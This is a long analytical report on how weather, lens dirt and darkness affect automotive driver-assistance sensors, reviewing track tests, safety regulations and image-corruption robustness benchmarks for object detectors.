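AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four 2020 models on a closed site in California: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A pump in the boot sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle speed. Over a square metre of glass, that equals 60 millimetres of rain an hour. A moving car runs into more drops than a stationary one, so lighter natural rain would wet the glass as much.

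The road, the air ahead and the radar stayed dry. The test therefore shows how water on the glass affects a camera, but not the effects of distant rain, spray from lorries or longer stopping distances on a wet road.

In the braking test, each car approached a stationary foam hatchback at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h) with adaptive cruise control on, and the driver did not brake. AAA planned four runs for each speed and condition. It dropped the Tiguan's braking results after learning that the car brakes on radar alone. The other three hit the target in this many runs:

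| Car and speed | Clear windscreen | Water | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave, 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave, 56 km/h | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 56 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 56 km/h | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The AAA Western and Central New York press release *Rained Out* led with pooled figures of collisions in 17 per cent of wet runs at the lower speed and 33 per cent at the higher. The first figure corresponds to two collisions in twelve runs, but there were only ten runs because AAA stopped testing the RAV4 at that speed after two hits, so the share was 20 per cent. More importantly, pooling makes the weakness look common to these systems, when the RAV4 accounts for five of the six wet collisions. The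 Santa Fe never touched the target, and the Enclave hit it less often in the wet than in the dry. AAA suggests that 56 km/h was close to the highest speed from which such systems could stop, which would explain the Enclave's collisions in clear conditions.

The RAV4 hit the target in five of six wet runs and none of eight clear ones. If water had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions happening in wet runs would be about 1 in 330, so luck is an unlikely explanation for this car's result.

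The RAV4's timings also show that it first detected the target on time. At 40 km/h it warned of the target from about 24 metres in both wet runs, as early as with a clear windscreen. In one of them it began to brake only 7 metres from the target, instead of the usual 18. In the other it began to brake at the usual distance but still hit the target at 19 km/h. In the worst collision, at 36 km/h, the car also warned and began to brake at normal distances. AAA counted braking as started once deceleration passed 0.1 g, so its figures do not show whether the car eased off the brakes afterwards. AAA does not offer a cause, but since the road was dry, a plausible explanation is that the software detected the target and then lost it, or became less certain of it, as water ran across the glass.

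Lane keeping depends more heavily on the camera, because radar cannot detect paint on a flat road. AAA drove each of the four cars at 45 mph (72 km/h) with the driver's grip loosened, four times with a clear windscreen and four times with water on it. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69 per cent). AAA gives no matching count for the clear runs, but the RAV4 left the lane once in them and the Enclave weaved from side to side throughout. The contrast was clearest in the Tiguan, which completed its clear runs but left the lane in all four wet ones.

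### A dirty windscreen in good light

For the dirt test, AAA dipped a 15-centimetre stamp with a pattern of spots into a mixture of dirt and insect remains and pressed it onto the glass in front of the camera. No car hit the target in 24 runs. In the lane-keeping test, the car ended up outside its lane in two of the 16 dirty runs and one of the 16 clear runs. AAA concluded that the dirt had made little difference.

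AAA's finding fits the slight, diffuse dimming that small specks near a lens cause. But AAA used only one density of dirt and says that a denser pattern might change the result. It also avoided low sun in all its tests to keep the light constant, so it did not test dirt combined with glare, the combination most likely to cause trouble. The result does not apply to exposed cameras in a car's outer bodywork, and carmakers could not safely rely on it for much beyond light spotting on a windscreen in good daylight.

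### Pedestrians at night

Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. Earlier IIHS research found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection lowers the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but it found no benefit on unlit roads at night. In the first IIHS night-time ratings, published in August 2022, four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade.

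*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) summarises a later IIHS track study that compared day and night. At night with low beams, cars responded later to an adult dummy and slowed less than they did by day. With high beams, they performed almost as well as by day. Much of the loss therefore comes from too little light on the pedestrian, which better headlights can reduce.

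Kidd and Spivey of IIHS then tested whether street lighting or brighter clothing would help too. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road from either side. Street lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US highway authorities recommend 20. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. Such strips help human drivers recognise the pattern of a walking body.

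The researchers made up to three runs in each of 26 combinations, 167 in all, and the cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of them. The CR-V did so in 84 per cent of its runs, the CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Forester in 2 per cent. With low beams, the cars cut their speed before impact by these averages:

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 at 0, 10 and 20 lux | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | only with street lighting | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100% |
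| White | only with street lighting | about 34% at all levels | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | no reduction | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | no reduction | no reduction | 100% in all runs but one |

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), which announced the study, warned that such clothing may make people invisible to these systems. The results for the strips support this warning, as neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all. The jacket helped the CX-5 on an unlit road, where the car shed 53 per cent of its speed instead of 30, but worsened its performance under the brightest lamps. At 20 lux, the CX-5 performed far worse with white clothing than with black. Reflecting more light therefore does not reliably make a pedestrian easier to detect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the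 software expects, and that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle" to cope with variations in how pedestrians look.

The Forester stopped for almost everything in the same light, so at least one production system could get enough information from the scene. Kidd and Spivey report that all three cars used cameras and two also had radar. Subaru's system uses two forward cameras and no forward radar. Two cameras can measure distance from the small difference between their views, so the car may detect an obstacle even when its shape is unusual. That could explain the result, but the study did not test it, and three cars are too few to separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software.

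The study included no daytime runs, so it cannot show how much of the poor performance was due to darkness. Its overall collision rate also depends on the mix of outfits and lighting the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to how often these cars would hit people on real roads.

The CR-V nevertheless did worse in the clothing study than its rating would suggest. Carrier Management (2025) reports that IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced", the second-highest grade, and the Forester "superior" in its night-time evaluation. The dummies in that evaluation wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the rating counts runs with high beams as well as low. In the clothing study, all but two of the 26 combinations used low beams. With high beams and a dummy in black, the CR-V did slow, by 40 per cent. Buyers could not have learned from the rating how much the car's performance depended on headlights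 and clothing.

### Fog halls and a popular video

Fog is harder to stage than a wet windscreen because it has to fill the whole distance between the car and the target. In AAA's faster runs, the Enclave first warned of the target from about 45 metres. Cerema, a French public research institute, has a fog chamber only about 30 metres long, which suits comparisons of stationary sensors better than braking tests. The Japan Automobile Research Institute has a hall of about 200 metres that can produce rain, fog and a low artificial sun. A car can reach town speeds there, but motorway speeds need more room. Few results have been published for named production cars in measured fog, and buyers can find no rating for performance in fog.

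In a March 2025 video, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y towards a child-sized dummy in several staged scenes. The Tesla stopped for a dummy standing in the road, for one that moved into its path and for one in front of dazzling lights. It hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and behind a heavy curtain of water, and it drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. A Lexus carrying lidar equipment from the supplier Luminar stopped every time.

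The Tesla was running Autopilot, not FSD. Rober did not give a measured visibility for the fog or a flow rate for the water, and he showed too few runs for viewers to judge how repeatable the results were. The Lexus was a demonstration vehicle with a different braking system, so the test compared two complete cars, not just camera and lidar. Footage of the wall scene shows Autopilot switching off just before impact, which led to a long argument about who or what had disengaged it.

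Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer did not react to the wall, while a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped. His runs suggest that such results can quickly go out of date, but the painted wall was a visual trick rather than a case of poor visibility, and he did not repeat the fog test. Rober's video shows that a camera-based car can drive into an obstacle in dense fog, but it does not establish the visibility at which the failure begins, which a driver or regulator would need to know.

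### How far a handful of runs can go

Four runs can reveal a frequent failure but are too few to rule out an occasional one. A car that fails in one approach out of ten will still pass four in a row about two times in three. AAA's 24 runs with dirt and no collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 12 per cent, even assuming the three cars are interchangeable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of approaches, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure in the same condition, which is expensive because of the foam targets and test drivers.

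The tests also do not show where performance begins to fall. AAA used one rate of water and one pattern of dirt. Kidd and Spivey used three levels of lighting. Between the upper two, 10 and 20 lux, the CX-5's response to a dummy in black rose from 31 to 84 per cent, but it is unknown where in that range the change occurs or whether it is gradual or sudden. Small differences in a condition can evidently have a large effect, and a test at a single level may fall on either side of such a change.

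Testing organisations specify their dummies closely so that results are comparable, but manufacturers can then tune their software to the specification. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real people, and they recommend varying the dummies' clothing. Similarly, if every rated test takes place in dry air, manufacturers have little commercial incentive to make their systems work well in fog.

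A car's software also changes during its life. The cars AAA tested are now six model years old, and many newer cars receive updates over the internet. A track result applies to one software version, and the owner usually cannot tell whether a later version behaves better or worse. Repeating a small set of tests after each major update would be more informative than running a large set once.

These studies measured braking and steering, but not whether the car detected that its view was poor. AAA recorded each car's collision warnings but does not report checking whether any car alerted the driver to an impaired camera. The RAV4 that warned on time but braked late would have given its driver some chance to act, unlike a car that neither warns nor brakes, but a collision count does not distinguish between them.

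### What rules and ratings now require

FMVSS 127, the US standard on automatic emergency braking that NHTSA issued in May 2024, covers one degraded condition, darkness. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars will have to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They will also have to brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. David Harkey, president of IIHS, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had specifically asked for the darkness requirement after its own research.

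Ambient light in the darkness tests may not exceed 0.2 lux. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, excludes light from the tested car from this limit, so the headlights provide nearly all the light. The cars must pass with both low and high beams. These conditions correspond to the unlit road in the clothing study, where the CR-V on low beam did not slow for a dummy in black even at 40 km/h.

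FMVSS 127 leaves out most other poor conditions. NHTSA does not run the tests in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility, and it avoids driving towards a low sun. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. A car could therefore comply and still be poor at detecting a stationary car on a dark motorway, the situation in the two BlueCruise crashes.

The standard requires the system to detect malfunctions, including those caused by an obstructed sensor, and to show the driver a warning, but it does not test the brakes with a sensor blocked. This requirement is closer to a rule on detecting degradation than anything in the crash scenarios. Its value will depend on how much dirt counts as an obstruction.

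On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for these requirements from 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* nevertheless reads like a final decision, and Land Line's *NHTSA* reports new deadlines that carmakers "now have". The proposal would also set out procedures for verifying that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver, which could strengthen the requirement on obstructed sensors.

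NHTSA justifies the delay partly with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its announcement includes no model names or failure rates. When it proposed the standard in 2023, NHTSA cited track research from 2020, including pedestrian tests in darkness with and without overhead lighting, as evidence that tougher tests were practicable. The agency now says the technology has progressed less than it expected.

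Carmakers have objected publicly mainly to the rule's speed requirements. Their trade association sued in early 2025, calling the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, and Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association considers the 100 km/h requirement unrealistic. Road-safety campaigners see no need for more time. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes one group's complaint that the government is delaying the braking rule while speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The public evidence does not show how much of the delay is due to darkness. The Forester's results suggest that good night-time detection at 40 km/h was already feasible in a mass-market 2023 model, but they do not cover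 higher speeds or how often the car brakes needlessly.

Consumer ratings could change faster than laws, but planned changes to the US government's star ratings have also been delayed. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed them from model year 2026 to 2027.

Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. Its procedure has long specified dry weather, visibility of more than a kilometre and no driving into direct sun. In 2026 it added variations to its standard crash-avoidance scenarios to check that cars can handle more than the exact scenes their engineers prepared for. This addresses part of Kidd and Spivey's criticism. However, varying the scene does not test graded levels of fog or dirt, and a high score in the standard scenarios is evidence of how a car handles darkness and traffic situations, not poor visibility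 in general.

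## Benchmarks that add graded weather, blur and dirt to clean recordings

On a test track, every extra level of fog or dirt requires another set of runs. Software can add fog or dirt to an existing recording at any strength, so the same street and cars can be shown in clear air and in increasingly thick fog. Researchers call this kind of artificial degradation a corruption, and each step in its strength a severity level. The method is cheap and exactly repeatable, but the fog is simulated, so a detector may score differently on a real foggy road.

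### From a clean recording to a score

The method starts with a recording made in good conditions, in which people have already marked the objects. A program applies one corruption, such as fog, to every test image at its mildest level and leaves the marks unchanged, because the corruption does not move the objects. A detector trained only on clean images then processes the altered copies, and the researcher calculates its average precision (AP). The researcher repeats these steps for every other level and corruption. The scene, traffic and detector stay the same throughout, so any fall in AP is due to the corruption alone.

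Keeping the labels from the clean recordings exaggerates the drop in score at high severity, because the detector is penalised for missing objects that nobody could have seen. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps about 0.25 per cent of its contrast, which is less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The car is no longer visible in the image, but the benchmark still counts a miss when the detector fails to find it.

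Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established the method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a test for networks that classify whole photographs. It has 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as heavy image compression), each at five levels. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied these corruptions to two general photo collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, and to the street scenes of Cityscapes. They asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark measures how a detector copes with corruptions it has not been trained on.

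Their main measure is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). If P(c,s) is the AP for corruption c at level s, the mPC averages it over all N_s levels and then over all N_c corruptions:

mPC = (1/N_c) · Σ_c [ (1/N_s) · Σ_s P(c,s) ]

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this mean by the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Suppose a detector has an AP of 40 per cent on clean images and scores 36, 33, 29, 24 and 18 at the five levels of fog. Its mean score in fog is 28, which is 0.70 of its clean score. But it keeps 90 per cent of its clean score in the mildest fog and only 45 per cent in the densest. Another detector with scores of 40, 39, 38, 19 and 4 has the same mean and the same ratio, although it keeps at least 95 per cent of its clean score up to level 3 and only 10 per cent at level 5. An engineer setting a maximum speed for each density of fog would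 treat the two very differently. The full mPC gives even less detail about fog, because it averages over 15 corruptions and gives fog no more weight than image compression.

The ratio can also make a poor detector look good, so it is informative only alongside the clean score. In one of Michaelis and colleagues' experiments on COCO, a detector with unusual training kept 66 per cent of its clean score on corrupted images, while the standard version kept 50 per cent. But the standard version scored higher on both clean images (36.3 against 21.5) and corrupted ones (18.2 against 14.1).

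### The tests of 2019 and a change in the training images

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, on all three collections. It kept 60 per cent of its clean score on Pascal VOC, 50 per cent on COCO and only 33 per cent on Cityscapes, where its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. They point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which in street scenes are often distant. These tests are seven years old, and their scores are out of date.

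A larger image encoder, the part of the network that first processes the picture, raised scores on both clean and corrupted COCO images by about five points. More elaborate processing after the encoder raised the clean score by up to five points but the corrupted score by only about two. Michaelis and colleagues infer that the later stages cannot recover information the encoder has lost.

They also trained the detector on the original images together with copies that a program had repainted, each in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting replaces the fine texture and keeps the layout. On corrupted Cityscapes images, the detector's AP rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its AP on clean images stayed at about 36. Training on repainted images alone cut the AP on clean images to 28.5.

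Their most useful result for driving comes from Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the same streets with carefully modelled fog. The standard detector's AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. At 600 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 78 per cent of its contrast and a driver would hardly think of slowing down, yet the detector's AP had fallen by a sixth. When the detector was also trained on the repainted copies, its AP at the three visibilities was 32.2, 29.9 and 26.2.

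### Benchmarks for lidar and for cameras with lidar

Image corruptions cannot test a detector that uses lidar. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) was an early benchmark for lidar-only detection on roads. The two most recent sets before it covered 7 and 15 corruptions and used three-dimensional models of single objects.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruptions of lidar and camera data, each at five levels of severity. Four are weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), and the others include sensor noise, missing lidar points, motion blur, deformed objects and misalignment between sensors. The researchers applied the corruptions to the validation sets (recordings kept out of training) of three public driving datasets to create nuScenes-C, Waymo-C and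 KITTI-C, though KITTI-C uses only 24 of the 27. Of the 24 detectors tested, those that combine lidar and cameras were the most robust, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Motion-related corruptions harmed detection more than weather did.

The newest scores come from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, published in September 2026. Their detector, RoboDistill, builds on SAM, a visual foundation model, which is a large network trained on a broad collection of images (here 11 million) that developers adapt to other tasks. The table gives nuScenes-C scores (mAP, averaged over the five levels) for RoboDistill, its predecessor *RoboFusion* (2024), and two older detectors from Dong and colleagues' comparison, BEVFormer and CenterPoint:

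| Detector | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| RoboFusion (both) | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| RoboDistill (cameras only) | 53.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| RoboDistill (lidar only) | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| RoboDistill (both) | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

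In artificial snow, BEVFormer kept 14 per cent of its score, while RoboDistill with cameras alone kept 96 per cent. The comparison is not fair, because RoboDistill's training included the corruptions used in the test. To prepare SAM for driving, Song and colleagues applied the benchmark's own corruption types to road images at all five levels, covered three-quarters of each image and trained the network to reconstruct the clean original. Michaelis and colleagues had asked developers using their benchmark to avoid training on its corruptions.

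Song and colleagues also tested a version with ordinary SAM, adapted to detection but without the special preparation. On KITTI-C, its AP for cars was 58.0 in snow, 56.8 in rain and 69.3 in fog. With the preparation, the scores were 85.5, 86.8 and 85.8. On clean images the two versions were only about one point apart, which suggests that practice on the corruptions explains most of the gain in artificial weather. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with road scenes, which the preparation also provided. The result resembles the one in *FogDrive*, where detectors trained in fog of a given density matched or nearly matched the clear-air score. How RoboDistill would perform in weather it had not practised on is still unknown.

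RoboDistill's most accurate version is also slow, processing three images a second on a data-centre processor, so a car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres between processed images. RoboDistill's score on nuScenes-C still drops to 48.3 when there are small errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement, so weather is no longer its weakest point on this benchmark.

How a detector combines its sensors also affects its robustness. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five lidar-camera detectors with ten corruptions at three levels of severity. Their scores on clean data were close, from 66.7 to 71.0 mAP. CMT, whose developers had trained it with one sensor's data randomly missing, was the most robust. SparseFusion came second. It searches for objects in the lidar data and the images separately and only then combines the results, so a fault in one sensor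 has less effect on the other.

TransFusion and DeepInteraction did worst. TransFusion bases its initial estimates of object positions on lidar alone, so damaged lidar data degraded its performance especially badly. DeepInteraction mixes the two sensors early and gives them equal weight, so noise in either one spreads. On clean data it had the same mAP as BEVFusion, the simplest of the five designs, but it was less robust. Among detectors of similar accuracy, the clean score is evidently a poor predictor of robustness, although Dong and colleagues had found that robustness rises with clean accuracy.

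### Artificial dirt and water on the lens

The benchmarks above degrade the air, the sensor's signal or the objects, but none simulates dirt on the lens. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds dirt, water, haze and scratches to images from the six cameras of the nuScenes dataset.

For dirt, their program divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and places patches at random in each, making them stronger where the picture is bright. It then adds three layers of patches, M₀ to M₂, to the original brightness I of each pixel:

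I′ = min( max( I + α · (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0 ), 255 )

The opacity α is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for light, moderate and heavy dirt, and the density of the patches also varies between levels. The outer functions keep the result within the range a pixel can hold. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the three layers add up to −400. Its brightness falls to 60 with light dirt and 20 with moderate dirt. With heavy dirt it would be −20, so the program sets it to 0.

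This formula subtracts brightness, while real dirt blocks a share of the light. If a speck blocks half the light, a difference of 20 brightness levels between a pedestrian and the road shrinks to 10. Subtracting the same amount from both leaves the difference at 20 until the darker one reaches black. According to Kumar and colleagues, the patches completely mask parts of the picture. They therefore resemble lumps of mud more than a film of dust.

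The water effect has two steps. The program first smears the whole image in one direction, with a blur pattern K derived from the shape of droplets, and then blends a layer of droplets O into the smeared image Ĩ:

Ĩ = I ∗ K, then I′ = (1 − α) · Ĩ + α · O

The symbol ∗ means that every pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The opacity α again takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but it controls only the droplet layer. The formula applies the full blur at every level.

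For haze, Kumar and colleagues took the outlines of soiled areas from WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye camera images, and softened their edges to obtain a mask M′ with values between 0 and 1. The program keeps the original image where the mask is 0 and substitutes a blurred version where it is 1:

I′ = I · (1 − M′) + G ∗ (I · M′)

G is a Gaussian blur, which blurs the image equally in all directions, and its width ranges from 15 to 251 pixels. The program adds scratches by laying pictures of real scratch marks over the image.

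To check the strength of these effects, they measured structural similarity, which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels, and water by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. The first two water levels differ little, probably because the blur dominates and is the same in both. Scratches lowered similarity by 0.34 and haze by only 0.07, so haze best matches degradation that a driver might overlook.

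Kumar and colleagues then ran three existing models. Two of them mark areas on a map seen from above, and their score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the marked and the true region divided by the area the two cover together:

| Model | Task and score | Clean | With occlusion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | Marking vehicles (IoU) | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| BEVCar | Marking roads and other map features (mean IoU) | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15.2% |
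| BEVFusion | Detecting objects (mAP) | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14.1% |

The table shows that the artificial occlusions reduce the models' performance, but little more. It gives one figure per model without identifying the effect or level that produced it, so the 14 per cent loss could come from light haze or heavy mud. The three models also do different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank them.

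### Rain in millimetres and fog in metres

A severity level such as "level 3" has meaning only within its own benchmark. Song and colleagues note that the levels in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C do not correspond to physical quantities such as snowfall or visibility. Beemelmanns and colleagues did tie their weather to such quantities, with fog at visibilities of about 300, 150 and 50 metres and snowfall of about 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour.

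*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) describes test software that defines weather and blur in physical units. SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, means working out from camera images how the camera has moved while building a map of its surroundings. Users can request rain of 50 millimetres an hour, fog with a visibility of 100 metres, or the motion blur produced by a given speed and exposure time. They can then compare the results with a weather report or with the limits of an operational design domain.

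A fog's visibility in metres depends on the contrast threshold used to define it. Hefny and colleagues calculate the fog's extinction coefficient as β = 3.912/V, where V is the visibility. This corresponds to a threshold of 2 per cent, while a 5 per cent threshold gives about 3/V. At a stated visibility of 100 metres, their fog is therefore denser than fog defined by the 5 per cent threshold, and a car 50 metres ahead keeps 14 per cent of its contrast instead of 22. Visibility figures from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if both use the same threshold.

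One study tested seven SLAM programs on three datasets. On a short drive from KITTI, the typical position error of ORB-SLAM3 was 0.13 metres on clean images and 0.17 metres in rain of 200 millimetres an hour, more than three times the wetting rate in AAA's test. Dirt on the lens alone made almost no difference, but rain and dirt together raised the error to 0.19 metres. The combination was also worse than either alone for the other two programs tested on this drive. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C normally apply one corruption at a time, so they miss such combinations.

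In fog at night, ORB-SLAM3's error in locating the car rose from 0.30 to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 to 21 metres. The testing software found this point by repeatedly halving the interval between a visibility at which ORB-SLAM3 worked and one at which it failed, which took 8 runs instead of the 37 needed to test every step. A benchmark with fixed levels at 50 and 20 metres would have shown that ORB-SLAM3 failed somewhere between them, but not where. The finding applies to one program on one drive of 200 images, and it does not cover the detection of other road users.

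### Comparing levels, distances and successive frames

The same severity level can be much harder for one effect than for another. In the nuScenes-C table, BEVFormer's score, averaged over the same five levels, fell by 86 per cent in snow, 21 per cent in fog and not at all in strong sunlight. The benchmark's designers chose how strong to make each effect, so these figures do not show that snow is four times as dangerous to cameras as fog. The sunlight result is also implausible for a camera-only detector. Real glare saturates pixels, so the simulated sun must be much weaker. Levels are also mismatched in *Occluded nuScenes*, where the lightest dirt alters the image about as much as the heaviest water.

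How much an image changes is also an unreliable common scale. Michaelis and colleagues compared how far each corruption shifts the pixel values with how much it harms detection, and found that detectors, if anything, coped better with the corruptions that shift pixels more. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local outlines in place, while scattered wrong pixels change few values but do great harm.

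None of these benchmarks weights its levels by how often they occur, so an average over levels also gives rare and common conditions equal weight. If the five levels of fog in the worked example made up 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 per cent of a region's foggy hours, the detector's mean score over those hours would be 32.8 instead of 28, and the ratio would be 0.82 instead of 0.70.

Artificial fog often fails to thicken with distance. The fog in ImageNet-C is a cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture, so it fades a pedestrian at 10 metres as much as a car at 100. Dong and colleagues used effects of this kind for their camera images but a physical model for lidar, so a detector that combines the two may receive inputs with mismatched fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoided this mismatch by converting their lidar fog settings into matching camera settings.

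Foggy Cityscapes and Hefny and colleagues' software calculate the fog at each pixel from the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Where a recording lacks these distances, Hefny and colleagues derive them from a pair of cameras or have another network estimate them from a single image. Any error in the estimated distance makes the fog in front of an object too thick or too thin. Kumar and colleagues' simplest lidar effect, which they describe as simulating fog or heavy rain, removes each point with the same probability, although real fog weakens distant echoes most.

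Real dirt stays in the same place on the lens between frames. Hefny and colleagues keep their specks fixed for a whole sequence, while Kumar and colleagues describe random placement and do not say whether a pattern persists. Whether the dirt moves matters for software that follows objects over time, but not for a detector that examines single images. Suppose dirt hides a fifth of the picture and the car ahead stays at about the same spot in the image. With fixed dirt, the chance that the car is hidden for five frames in a row is one in five. If the dirt jumps to a new random place in every frame, the chance is about one in 3,000, and tracking software can easily bridge the gaps. Moving dirt therefore makes a system look more robust than it is. It also removes an important clue for software that tries to recognise dirt, because a real mark on the lens stays still while the scene moves.

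### Artificial scores against scores in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined directly whether artificial scores predict real ones. They took a large number of networks that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes. They scored each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at level 3, and again on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Then they calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation:

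| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The other rows do not support the broad conclusion that Agnihotri and colleagues draw from the first row, that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute and "we do not need to go into the wild" for test images. For fog, artificial scores can account for 12 per cent of the differences between networks (the square of the correlation), so a network's score in this artificial fog would tell a developer very little about how it ranks in real fog. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

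The missing distances may explain the poor result for fog, but the test does not establish this. Frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, also ignores distance, yet it predicts performance in real fog much better. The high correlation for the mean may arise because newer and larger networks tend to score higher on every test, and Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores without removing the differences that exist on clean images. Most importantly, a correlation concerns the order of the networks, so it would be just as high if real snow lowered every network's score by twice as many points as artificial snow.

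The size of the loss is a separate matter, and the older work of Michaelis and colleagues contains some evidence on it. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather or daytime images from BDD100k, a large collection of real drives, and tested it on images labelled as rainy, snowy or taken at night. They also repeated the training with repainted copies:

| Test | AP in clean or clear images | AP in the condition, standard training | AP in the condition, with repainted copies |
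|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 artificial corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, artificial fog (150 m) | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100k, real rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100k, real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100k, real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The artificial corruptions cut the detector's score by two-thirds, while real night cut it by 28 per cent, real snow by 15 per cent and real rain by almost nothing. The change in training recovered about a fifth of the points lost to the 15 corruptions and 42 per cent of those lost to artificial fog, but only 14 per cent of the loss in real snow and 12 per cent of the loss at night. Michaelis and colleagues take the results as evidence that artificial and natural degradation are connected. The direction of the effect was the same in every test, but the change in training recovered a smaller share of the loss on real images.

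Dong and colleagues also report that scores in their artificial weather were consistent with scores in real bad weather, though they acknowledge that a gap remains.

The BDD100k figures probably understate the harm that real weather does. Michaelis and colleagues note that many of the images labelled as rainy show only a wet road without falling rain, so the loss of 0.2 points is weak evidence about the effect of a downpour. The artificial tests have a known severity, but their realism is uncertain. Nobody measured how hard it was raining in the real BDD100k photographs, so a firm comparison needs real recordings with a measured rate of rain or a measured visibility.

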